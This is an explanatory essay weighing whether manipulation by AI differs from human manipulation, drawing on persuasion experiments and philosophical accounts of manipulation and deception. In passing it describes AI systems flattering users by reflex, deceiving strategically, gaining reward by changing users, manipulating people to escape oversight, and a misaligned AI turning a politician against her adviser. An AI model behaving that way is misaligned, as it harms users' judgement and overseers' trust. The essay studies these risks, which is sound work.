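# Is manipulation by AI a distinct threat, or do the defences against human persuaders already cover it?

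## The argument that the same defences work against humans and AI

People faced manipulators long before there were computers, and they have defences against them. Some thinkers hold that these are the only defences anybody needs against a persuasive machine, however clever it becomes. An AI system manipulates people when it changes what they believe, want or do by tricking them, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement. Experts disagree about where this shades into honest persuasion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report lists several possible harms: malicious actors could use AI to push people into harmful decisions, political actors could use it to spread extremist views, and an AI system could manipulate people to escape human oversight.

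In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) staged thousands of text conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to change a participant's mind about a policy. In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Across the experiments, the human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters.

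Afterwards, the woman wonders what would have helped her resist being persuaded. With either the chatbot or the debater, she could have asked where the figures came from, whether they were relevant to the conclusion, what an opponent would have replied, and who stood to gain if she changed her mind. It is hard to name another question that she needed only for the chatbot.

Her questions apply three familiar defences. Critical thinking is the habit of asking for evidence, looking for gaps in the reasoning and considering other explanations before accepting a claim. Judging an argument on its merit means weighing how well the evidence supports its premises and how well the premises support the conclusion, whoever makes the argument. Resisting authority means rejecting a claim supported only by the standing or confidence of its source.

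The chatbot is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text will continue. Its developers also train it to give answers that people like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls prediction and human approval the two main driving forces of learning in current general-purpose systems. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far surpass the best human minds at practically every intellectual task, presumably including persuasion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the term has a definite meaning. They argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale and that people with good tools keep extending what they can do.

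### Four premises

People make this argument more often in conversation than in print. *Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) listed three things that people mean by an AI "hacking" a person: getting them to take a particular action, changing their values, or overwhelming their independence altogether. Several readers were sceptical. One replied that humans had been doing this to each other for thousands of years, and asked why an AI's ways of affecting a person should differ from another person's. Another said that being a computer does not give anyone "charisma powers". Critical rationalists, who draw on the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch, are similarly optimistic. According to a summary of their position that an opponent wrote for *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, and that they apparently accepted, humanity already knows how to live safely among creative minds by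 educating them and reasoning with them.

Nobody in these exchanges set the argument out in steps. It seems to need four.

1. A persuader reaches a mind only through messages that the hearer evaluates.
2. The merit of an argument does not depend on who makes it.
3. The skills that screen human manipulators examine the message and the speaker's motives.
4. AI has no channel to the mind that humans lack.

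Therefore the same defences apply.

Whatever an AI sends arrives by a route that humans also use (4), and it has no effect until the hearer has evaluated it (1). The skills in (3) are applied to messages and motives, so people can use them whether the sender is a human or an AI. Premise (2) rules out the objection that an argument changes in quality when a machine makes it. If all four premises are true, the defences apply to AI, but this does not show that they will work.

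The argument depends heavily on what "evaluates" means in (1). On a weak reading, the hearer merely has the chance to evaluate what she is told, which is close to a truism about text on a screen and gives her no protection if she doesn't take that chance. On a strong reading, nothing influences her unless it survives her evaluation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, from manipulation, which circumvents or degrades the capacity to reason. By these definitions, the strong premise describes honest persuasion well enough but is false of manipulation, which is what the defences are meant to stop.

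This is a bigger problem for the premise than for the conclusion, because human manipulators also get around judgement. A contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Charles Manson, who seems to have held his followers through drugs and power games that can't be explained as arguments. To undermine the conclusion, a critic would have to find a way of getting around judgement that only machines can use. The section "Persuasion, manipulation and deception told apart" gives the definitions, and "Influence that does not arrive as an argument" discusses methods that might be unique to machines.

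Premise (2) is hard to fault as a point of logic, because true premises that support a conclusion support it just as well when a liar recites them. McKenna (2025) reports in *Sophistry on steroids* that some philosophers worry listeners cannot separate the persuasive power of an argument from that of the person giving it, especially when that person has power over them. But this worry is about persuasive power, and it doesn't show that an argument's merit depends on who gives it.

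*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, contains a harder objection. Suppose AI becomes far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. Convincing arguments for false conclusions would then be common, and the fact that an argument convinced someone would be poor evidence that its conclusion was true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, a reason to distrust how you arrived at a belief rather than a reason to think the belief false. Each argument would have the same merit as before, and premise (2) would stand, but people would lose confidence that they can judge that merit. "The case that people can judge any arguer" gives the best reasons for thinking they can. Two later sections, "Judging arguments on merit when someone else chose the evidence" and "A persuader whose arguments no person can check", cover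 conditions that make it harder.

Evolutionary psychology supports premise (3). McKenna writes that people are primed to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, and that this is one reason why propaganda and advertising usually achieve so little. With a chatbot it is less clear whose motives to inspect, since many philosophers deny that AI systems have intentions at all. McKenna's answer is to treat AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television, and to look for the intentions in the people who use it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it gives the woman in the example a different task. She could notice the debater's wish to win during the conversation itself. To learn what the chatbot's operator wanted, she would have to look into a company or a campaign that the conversation may never have mentioned. And if a system pursued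 an aim that nobody had given it, there would be no operator's motive to find. The sections "Warnings and critical-thinking lessons put to the test" and "Resisting authority and judging the source" cover the evidence on how well people use these skills and whether anyone can teach them.

Armstrong's readers took the remaining premise, (4), to be obvious. A chatbot sends text, as people have long done. However, some persuaders may use that channel better than others. The LessWrong discussion also describes how a persuader who could simulate a person accurately might try many arguments on the simulation and send only the one that worked. This would involve no new channel, and political campaigns do a cruder version when they test slogans on focus groups. So premise (4) can be true even if an AI uses the channel more effectively than people do. "AI against skilled human persuaders" compares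 how well the two use it.

### The same lock, a stronger burglar

The conclusion combines two claims. The sameness claim is that the defences against manipulation by AI are the same as those against manipulation by humans. The sufficiency claim, which is stronger, is that those defences, as people now have them, are enough against AI. A front-door lock that has kept out every burglar in the district might still be broken by a much stronger one. The householder's defence against him is the same as against the others, a lock that holds the door shut, but it isn't strong enough. In this case the sameness claim is true and the sufficiency claim is false.

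The claims that the same defences work against humans and AI, and that they are enough, both need to be more precise before anyone can test them. A defence described as loosely as "think before you believe" would count as the same against anything. A more useful test is whether someone who had learned to handle human manipulators, but had learned nothing about machines, would already know what to do with a chatbot, even if she did not always manage to do it. A fair standard for "enough" is that AI should mislead people no more often, and no more harmfully, than human persuaders already do. Requiring that nobody is ever fooled would be too strict, since human manipulators fool people every day.

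To show that the defences are sufficient, the argument needs a fifth premise, which its defenders seldom state: that no AI uses the shared channel much better than the humans the defences already stop. There are reasons to believe it. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined their techniques, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that language models add almost nothing to the most persuasive messages humans can already produce. McKenna suspects that there may be limits on how persuadable humans are that no amount of cleverness would overcome.

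On the other side, Bengio and colleagues allow that people have some defences against human manipulators, but think these may not protect them from a superintelligence. They compare the gap between people and a superintelligence to the one between a child and an adult. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly warns that people "without strong enough defences" may come to believe more falsehoods. That warning is about the strength of the defences and doesn't imply that they are the wrong kind.

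Armstrong's answer to his readers shows how widely the two claims can diverge. He observed that people often sort methods of persuasion by how well they work. A quiet, rational talk of twenty minutes is fine, while keeping someone awake for twenty days and repeating the same thing to them is brainwashing. The danger he saw was an AI that could get the results of brainwashing from the quiet talk. He then offered a formal test. Let C be a condition imposed on the AI, such as allowing it only a short text chat. If the AI can convince any human of any belief B under C, then C does not constrain the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. (He added that C might be inadequate even if the AI fell short of this.) The test does not require a new channel, so premise (4) could be entirely true of such an AI and the existing defences would still fail.

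### What "distinct" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI manipulation is a distinct threat are often using the word differently. It has at least four meanings here.

A threat distinct in kind would work by a route that human persuaders do not have. According to premise (4), AI has no such route. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, claims "a difference in kind" in *The Coming AI Hackers*, but the features he cites are the speed, scale and scope with which AI will find and exploit weaknesses in human systems, and these are all differences of degree. Perhaps he thinks that a large enough difference of degree becomes one of kind. That may be right for some purposes, but it does not give AI a route that human persuaders lack.

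AI manipulation would be distinct in strength if each encounter moved people further than a human could. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because human persuaders are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. They emphasise self-interest. In many tests of AI persuasion, participants have nothing at stake, or something as small as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, and success in those tests does little to show whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will.

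Scale is a separate concern, and McKenna's main one. Anyone with the resources to build an AI persuader can easily deploy it to millions of people, even if it is no better than a human, and a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments everyone else draws on. Someone who sees through 99 of every 100 attempts at manipulation, and meets ten a year, is fooled about once a decade. If she meets a thousand a year and is just as careful, she is fooled about ten times a year. Her defences are as good as before, but it would be odd to tell her that nothing had changed.

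Finally, a threat can be distinct because it calls for a different remedy. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, imagines a busy politician whose AI, having been right about much else, gradually convinces her that a longtime adviser is working against her. A commenter answered that AI persuaders would resemble human technical advisers, who exaggerate the dangers in their own field and have political biases, and that democracies have survived those advisers. The author thought this comparison too reassuring, because human advisers have done limited damage only while the politician still did most of the checking herself, and an AI that summarises her documents and filters her information takes over that checking.

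The commenter had made an exception for a world in which decision makers understand so little, even with rival advisers to help them, that they have to defer on a massive scale. Their problem would then be how to get advisers that deserve their trust, and "persuasion" seemed to the commenter the wrong name for that problem. Telling the politician to think more critically would not help her much. Someone else would have to test the adviser before she used it. "Protection that does not depend on the individual" examines this kind of remedy.

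## Persuasion, manipulation and deception told apart

Whether careful evaluation can stop manipulation depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers have not settled that. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* defines the terms in one common way. Influence is any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking and that she could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion relies on open argument and evidence. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions, and deception is manipulation that works by giving her false beliefs. These definitions are useful, but philosophers have long disputed whether manipulation must be covert, as this one requires.

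### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow. It would cover a subliminal advert that sold more Coke without anyone noticing the message, but hardly anything else, and real subliminal advertising almost certainly has no such effect. A man who makes a friend feel guilty for refusing him a favour is manipulating her, but he hasn't stopped her from deliberating. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and a good suit worn to an interview.

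Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin that raises a different difficulty. A politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. This looks like manipulation, yet she engaged the voters' reason throughout. One could doubt that it is manipulation, since the voters ended up with well-supported beliefs about the environment, but they were wrong about the politician. Someone who judged her arguments only on their merits would rightly accept them and might still vote for the wrong person.

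A version of the bypassing idea that has become popular with writers on technology treats manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing people in a way they aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly refers to influence without a person's "full awareness or understanding", and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. On this view, exposing manipulation should stop it from working. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim, and people can know that a relative is trying to make them feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and give in.

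Philosophers have defended versions of the trickery account since at least 1980. In an influential 1996 version, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, for example that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. He defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago fits this definition because he fills Othello with false suspicion and unwarranted jealousy. The nagging teenager doesn't, because his parent need not end up with any false belief or misplaced emotion.

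The view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion explains the teenager's case better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is intimidated and takes it, though he remains unconvinced. This view doesn't explain pure misdirection well, because someone can misdirect a person without pressuring him at all. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through it.

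None of the three defences would help the patient much. He already finds the argument for the drug weak and hasn't accepted any claim on the doctor's authority, but he finds it awkward to say no. So critical thinking was never a complete protection against human manipulators, and a chatbot that wore people down by nagging would exploit a gap that already existed.

Several philosophers have tried to explain both trickery and pressure with a single account of manipulation. Noggle now argues that both work by inducing mistakes: trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent, because they choose a means of influence for its effectiveness and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation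 as a cluster of features that cases share to different degrees. These accounts grew largely out of human examples, but nothing in trickery or pressure as such requires a human, so the accounts alone don't show that AI manipulation differs in kind.

### Good reasons with something left out

Anna is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably take as a reason to doubt her strong pro-choice position. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is true and relevant.

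Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines rational manipulation by five conditions. The persuader aims to convince a listener of a thesis. She believes the thesis is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that he might treat as important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds that information because she fears it will mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

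Under the last condition, a politician or salesperson who argues one side is usually not engaged in rational manipulation, because listeners know to look elsewhere for the other side. Nor is a persuader who runs out of time. Neither exception applies to Anna, and Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob even if her conclusion is true, because her strategy works only while he is unaware of it and because she has put her judgement in place of his.

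Breakey argues that although Bob could do his own research, he has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Breakey adds that Bob can't protect himself by thinking more objectively, as he might with a catchy jingle, because Anna has interfered with the reasoning he would use. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because although calm reflection can't supply the missing fact, it can prompt Bob to ask what an opponent would say.

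The listener's expectations of the speaker therefore matter a great deal. Breakey's harder cases involve mixed roles, such as a best friend who sells cars and might, as a friend, be expected to mention the faults. Chatbots can easily end up in a mixed role. If a chatbot answers a user's questions impartially for months and then argues for a particular product on its operator's instructions, it is selling to someone who trusts it as they would a friend.

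### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Anna withholds the facts on purpose. It is less clear that a chatbot can do anything on purpose. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that people tend to conflate. The general requirement is that manipulators must be able to form intentions at all, and the specific one is that they must have a particular intention, such as to make someone believe a falsehood.

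The specific requirement looks too strong even for humans. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and so manipulates them into feeling guilty, without consciously meaning to. Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. But Baron also finds something odd in the apology "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I didn't realise I was doing it", which gives the general requirement some support.

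If manipulation always requires intention and AI systems have none, they cannot manipulate anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats this as a false negative in the trickery account. An algorithm might test thousands of notifications and keep those that hold people's attention, producing a set that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing an intention to the system from its designers, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects. That works well when somebody wanted the result. Otherwise, only the foreseeable effects are left, and imputing an intention from them is closer to applying a liability rule than to finding out what anyone intended.

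In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a substitute. They describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. To find incentives, they draw a diagram of what causes what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. For example, if a system that recommends posts is rewarded in training for total engagement over many steps, today's post can affect what the user is like next week, which in turn affects next week's reward. The system can therefore increase its reward by changing the user.

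The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If developers reward a model for pleasing people, it can get that reward by improving the user's mood, and praise may work whether or not the user deserves it. If they reward it for winning arguments, it is rewarded equally for convincing the user of something false or something true. Developers need not intend either result. But these incentives don't guarantee manipulation, and a model can also learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative text.

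Carroll and colleagues attribute "intent" to a system only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. The test is still hard to apply because it may require knowing how the system represents the world, which researchers can't easily determine for a language model.

Users would be sensible to ask about an AI's incentives where they would normally ask about motives, much as customers ask whether a shop assistant works on commission. But the shop assistant knows the answer, and customers have a fair idea of how commission affects sales talk, whereas few users know what a developer rewarded or what habits the reward produced.

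### Tarsney's case for stricter standards

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, makes the clearest philosophical case for treating AI differently. He begins with mild deceptions that people tolerate in each other. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whether she is or not. A carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks the damage stays manageable for two reasons. First, people expect this behaviour and understand human psychology well enough, by intuition, to adjust for it. Second, people are roughly equal in intellect and eloquence, which limits how far anyone can exploit others by subtle means, so a swindler generally needs outright lies to take someone's life savings.

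AI could undermine both conditions. It can produce personalised messages and conversations for millions of people at once, and future systems may mislead very effectively without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to rely on AI assistants as blindly as Tarsney relies on his navigation app, which could easily route him past particular billboards. Following earlier work on truthful AI, he adds that strict rules may be easier to enforce on machines than on people, and that a machine's freedom to lie may matter less than a person's.

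Tarsney defines deception and manipulation by how a statement tends to affect the listener, not by the speaker's intentions. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has enough time to deliberate, though Tarsney does not assume that she deliberates well.

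Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but would endorse 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that moves her to 0.5 isn't deceptive, because it brings her closer to 0.6. A statement that moves her to 0.2 or 0.95 is deceptive, because it leaves her further from 0.6 than when she started. Overselling a claim can therefore count as deception even when the listener should believe it more than she does.

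Tarsney's standard is the listener's own considered view, because he fears paternalism. A standard of rational belief would allow a system to hide evidence of vaccine side effects to bring people to the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. He also drops Carroll and colleagues' requirement that manipulation be covert, arguing that adverts and political messages can manipulate people who know exactly what they are seeing.

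Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that these definitions count honest errors as deception. Suppose a model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, represents it as true, and repeats it to a user. By Tarsney's definition, its statement is deceptive. Thormann would reserve "strategic deception" for a system that represents a claim as false and acts as it does because it aims to make someone believe that claim. (He defines "represents" and "aims" by the role an internal state plays in guiding behaviour, broadly enough that even a thermostat has a few such states.) Such a system can tailor its falsehoods to its listener, which Thormann thinks makes it more dangerous than one that is merely mistaken.

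Thormann and Tarsney are mostly answering different questions, as Thormann partly acknowledges. Tarsney defined deceptive statements but did not define strategic deception. A user who wants to avoid false beliefs should worry about both kinds of falsehood, but someone deciding whether to trust a system with more power should care a good deal about which kind it produces.

Other difficulties with Tarsney's standard seem harder to set aside. Almost any statement will leave some listener further from the truth about something, so somebody has to choose which questions count. Somebody also has to choose the order in which the listener reads "all available information", which can affect what she concludes. Tarsney admits that testing a single model directly against his standard would take thousands of hours of human work. And because the standard concerns only where people end up, a trick that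 leads someone to a choice she would have endorsed anyway is not manipulative, though many would say it still was. For example, if Bob would have come to agree with Anna after reading everything, her silence is manipulative under Breakey's definition but not under Tarsney's.

Even if Tarsney is right, the sameness claim could survive, because the stricter standards apply to those who build and deploy AI, while the sameness claim is about what listeners should do. His point about equal intellects counts against the sufficiency claim, since it implies that existing defences have worked partly because the attackers were weak. His point about expectations is a bigger problem for the sameness claim. Someone who has learned to handle human manipulators knows roughly how much to discount a lawyer's confidence, but she can't work out from that experience how much to discount a chatbot's.

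### Four test cases

Suppose a chatbot recommends a car and mentions its safety award, but omits a rival car's better one, an example adapted from Tarsney's carmaker case. The buyer is reasoning fully and nobody is pressuring her, so neither the strict bypassing account nor the pressure account applies. The omission is hidden, and it is trickery if someone intended her to draw the wrong comparison. It is rational manipulation only if the persuader sincerely thinks the recommended car is better and she had no reason to expect a sales pitch. Tarsney's account requires only that the full facts would have left her with a different view.

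Judging the argument on its merit helps her little here, because what she has read is true and does support the conclusion. She can resist the award's authority by asking who gave it and why that should impress her. Her main defence is critical thinking, which here means asking what is missing. She can put that question directly to a chatbot, and ask it whether an impartial auditor would call its last answer misleading. Tarsney thinks such questions are useful but unreliable, since a capable system might discourage them or answer them misleadingly, and an unwary user won't ask them. All of this holds for a human seller too. "Judging arguments on merit when someone else chose the evidence" works out what a listener can still infer from selected evidence.

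Flattery is harder to classify. A user shows a chatbot his plan for a restaurant, hears that it is brilliant, and quits his job. The praise is open, but its purpose may be hidden. If the plan is poor, he now has a false belief and misplaced pride, which would be trickery if anyone had intended them. But Thormann points out that a model may flatter by reflex, because contradicting users earned it bad ratings, without aiming to make anyone believe anything. Tarsney's definition covers this reflex too, provided the user would have decided against taking the plan's risks under semi-ideal conditions. Flattery isn't always harmful. Jongepier and Klenk note that it is common in early romance, where people may enjoy it.

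"Brilliant" comes with no argument, so he has no reasoning to judge until he asks for some. Thinking critically would mean asking, and resisting authority would mean not accepting the verdict just because the chatbot sounds like someone who knows about restaurants. Both defences apply more easily to the claim than to the pleasure of hearing it, which may be why he doesn't ask. With a human flatterer, he could at least wonder what the man wanted from him. A model that flatters by reflex has no such motive, and he might take that as a sign of sincerity.

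The seahorse emoji is the sincere but mistaken case. In Thormann's version, the user asks for a source and the model links to one of the forum posts behind its mistake. No one is pressuring the user or trying to trick her, and the model's statement is clearly objectionable only under Tarsney's definition. All three defences still apply. The user can refuse to take the model's word for it, judge a forum post to be weak evidence, and look for the emoji on her phone. Searching for a hidden motive would be useless, as it would be with an honest friend who has the day wrong because her phone does.

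In a final hypothetical case, a woman writes a post about a local housing scheme with an assistant whose sentence completions lean in favour of the scheme. She accepts several to save time, and by the end she is rather in favour of it herself. The hidden-influence account fits this case well if she hasn't noticed the lean. The trickery account fits only if someone designed the lean, and the pressure account only if she felt pushed to accept. Tarsney would ask whether she has moved away from the view she would endorse after reading up on the scheme, and she may have moved towards that view.

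None of the three defences seems likely to be triggered, because each responds to somebody else's claim, and the words in front of her look like her own. She could apply critical thinking and judgement on the merits by rereading the draft as if a stranger had sent it, but she would first need a reason to be suspicious. Resisting authority doesn't apply at all, because nobody has asserted anything. The experiments on such assistants come later, in "Influence that does not arrive as an argument".

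Humans have long influenced each other in comparable ways. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, according to Carroll and colleagues, because people tend to stay with the default. Defenders of such "nudges" sometimes reply that a form must have some default, and a writing assistant must likewise suggest something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a crowded underground train, who is bound to bump into people but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. By the same reasoning, the defence fails when a company deliberately biases its assistant's suggestions. If the bias came from the training text and nobody chose it, it is more like an accidental bump, and the complaint against the company would have to be Klenk's, that it didn't take enough care over how its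 product influences people.

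## The case that people can judge any arguer

The defences against human manipulators can protect people from a machine only if people can judge its arguments, which seems doubtful if the machine is much cleverer than they are. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, gives the most ambitious reason for thinking they can. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he predicts that artificial scientists, mathematicians and philosophers will never "wield concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding". A reader put that passage to the mathematician Olle Häggström in the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), and the exchange that followed contains one of the sharper objections to it.

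### Why no argument should be beyond human understanding

Deutsch explained his reasoning in the writer Sam Harris's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). Explanations are a form of information, and there is basically only one way to process information, the kind of computation Alan Turing described. A universal computer can transform information in any way, given the right program, enough memory and enough time. Human brains are universal in this sense. As Deutsch points out in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, a person doing mental arithmetic can imitate Turing's idealised computer step by step. Another mind can therefore surpass people only in memory, speed or knowledge, and cannot have a kind of thinking that is closed to them.

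Harris suggested that a superintelligent alien might be no more able to explain what it knows to humans than a human would be to explain quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that the chicken lacks the memory, and also doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. People do know these things, and if an alien's idea needed more memory than a brain has, they could add some, as they have been doing since they invented writing.

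Deutsch comes closest to discussing persuasion when he and Harris consider fast-thinking AIs whose ideas begin to drift away from ours. He says people can adopt the new ideas if they are better and "persuade them", meaning the AIs, if they are worse. He doesn't ask whether humans could hold out against an AI that argued well for something false. Anyone who uses universality to defend the sameness claim is therefore making an inference that Deutsch did not draw, and it needs the further assumption that anyone who can understand an argument can find what is wrong with it.

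Häggström objected that if universality protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also show that he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The reader fairly protested that Deutsch had never claimed any such protection. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch accepts that artificial people could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But the chess example is a good objection to the extra step. An amateur can understand each of Carlsen's moves, including the trap once he has fallen into it, and still lose because he didn't see it in time. Similarly, a listener might be capable of understanding the flaw in an argument and not find it before she acts.

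Deutsch's philosophy, which follows Popper's, offers a good reply. Unlike a chess player, who has to move before his clock runs out, a listener seldom has to accept an argument. Deutsch told Harris that nobody needs to adopt a scientific theory when it survives criticism; "it's just not discarded". Someone who can't answer a chatbot's case for a policy can likewise leave it unanswered for now, without accepting it, and come back to it next week. This protects her beliefs better than her decisions. If she has to vote on Thursday or sign a contract tonight, she has to choose even if she leaves the question open, which is why salesmen have long invented deadlines.

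### What holds before anyone can upgrade a brain

Deutsch sets aside differences of speed and memory because technology can remove them. In *David Deutsch*, another interview, Patel disputes that anyone could expand their speed and memory so easily. Harris had pressed the same point, saying that AIs that think a million times faster than their makers would get through about 20,000 years of scheming in a week. Deutsch answered that the AIs would first have done one year of thinking, and would at that stage want to take people along with them. He also expected brain add-ons to arrive before machines that could outpace us within minutes.

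Harris then asked what would happen if superhuman AI were easier to build than the add-ons, so that people needed the AI's help to design them. Deutsch found this "a bit implausible", but granted it for the sake of argument. He compared the outcome to meeting our own descendants 20,000 years from now, whose values might strike us as horrible when in fact they weren't. This comparison addresses the worry that unfamiliar values must be bad, but it doesn't explain how a person with an ordinary brain could check the reasoning of something that thinks far faster than she does. Deutsch then agreed with Harris that he was making two separate claims. He thinks it must be true that minds can in principle bridge any gap between them, but he claims only that people can manage AI well "if we play our cards right".

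If Deutsch is right about computation, then even before the add-ons exist, an AI's argument contains nothing that human minds could never understand. But speed limits how much of the argument a person can check in the time available. Speed is also hard to set aside because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over expert persuaders vanished at human speed (see "AI against skilled human persuaders"). Ordinary tools narrow the gap a little. Deutsch told Sana that a human can have a fast computer just as an AI can, and he reckons that language models have roughly doubled his writing speed. However, someone who uses one AI to check another has to trust the checker, and "A persuader whose arguments no person can check" covers cases in which even a lifetime would be too short to check the argument.

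People also don't always learn what they are able to learn. Patel asked Deutsch whether American adults in the lowest band of a literacy survey could explain quantum computing. These adults, 21 to 24 per cent of the total, have trouble finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch thought they could in principle, because a problem affecting so many people must lie in what they have learned and not in their brains. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but Deutsch is sure Hall never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work. Similarly, many people who could learn to take apart a misleading argument about pensions will never do the work to learn how.

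Deutsch's own account of prehistory is even harder to reconcile with an optimistic reading of universality. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people had the mental potential of modern humans but made almost no progress, because their cultures trained that potential out of them. Children began as "paragons of critical thought" but became adults psychologically unable to depart from tradition. If that is right, universal minds can be manipulated almost completely for their whole lives, which counts heavily against the sufficiency claim. The account fits the sameness claim fairly well, since the manipulators were the children's own parents and elders.

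### Traditions of criticism

On Deutsch's account, a change in their culture finally freed people. Popper used the phrase "traditions of criticism" for settled customs that protect fault-finding, such as voting rulers out or letting students prove their professors wrong. In a dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Walker hosted, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that these traditions are how a stable society makes room for creative people, and that "exactly this would apply to an AGI". By an AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means a program that can create explanations as humans do, and he would count it as a person. He estimates that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society, and he thinks society could do better with AGIs if it took the problem seriously.

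He is discussing how to raise AGIs as members of society, with rights and an education, so that they don't become its enemies. Applying this to persuasion is again an inference, though a natural one. If critics can answer a persuader in public, listeners don't each have to find every flaw alone. An amateur playing Carlsen would do much better with several grandmasters advising him and a week for each move. Public criticism is probably a stronger defence than the critical thinking of one person with a chatbot.

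The case that people can judge any arguer depends on critics being able to see what the persuader has said. A politician's speech reaches her opponents as well as her supporters, whereas a chatbot can make a different argument to each user in private. Con artists also prefer to work in private, so this weakness isn't new, but unlike them, a chatbot can hold a million conversations at once.

The part of Deutsch's view that concerns upbringing also doesn't fit today's chatbots, at least as he sees them. In *The Deutsch Files I*, he told Naval that programs like GPT-4 have no understanding, even of what they have just written, and that he couldn't fathom why anyone took one for a person. If he is right, a chatbot can't join a community or acquire a stake in its survival. People can still criticise what it writes. A bad argument is open to the same objections, and can mislead people just as well,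 whether or not its author understood it.

### Vigilance that evolved among human speakers

Deutsch's argument concerns what people are capable of. Dan Sperber, Fabrice Clément, Christophe Heintz and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people are also disposed to check what they hear. They reason that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. If speakers misled listeners too often, listeners would do better to stop listening, and then speakers would gain nothing by talking. Sperber and colleagues infer that humans must have evolved ways of filtering one another's testimony, because humans depend on it far more than any other animal does.

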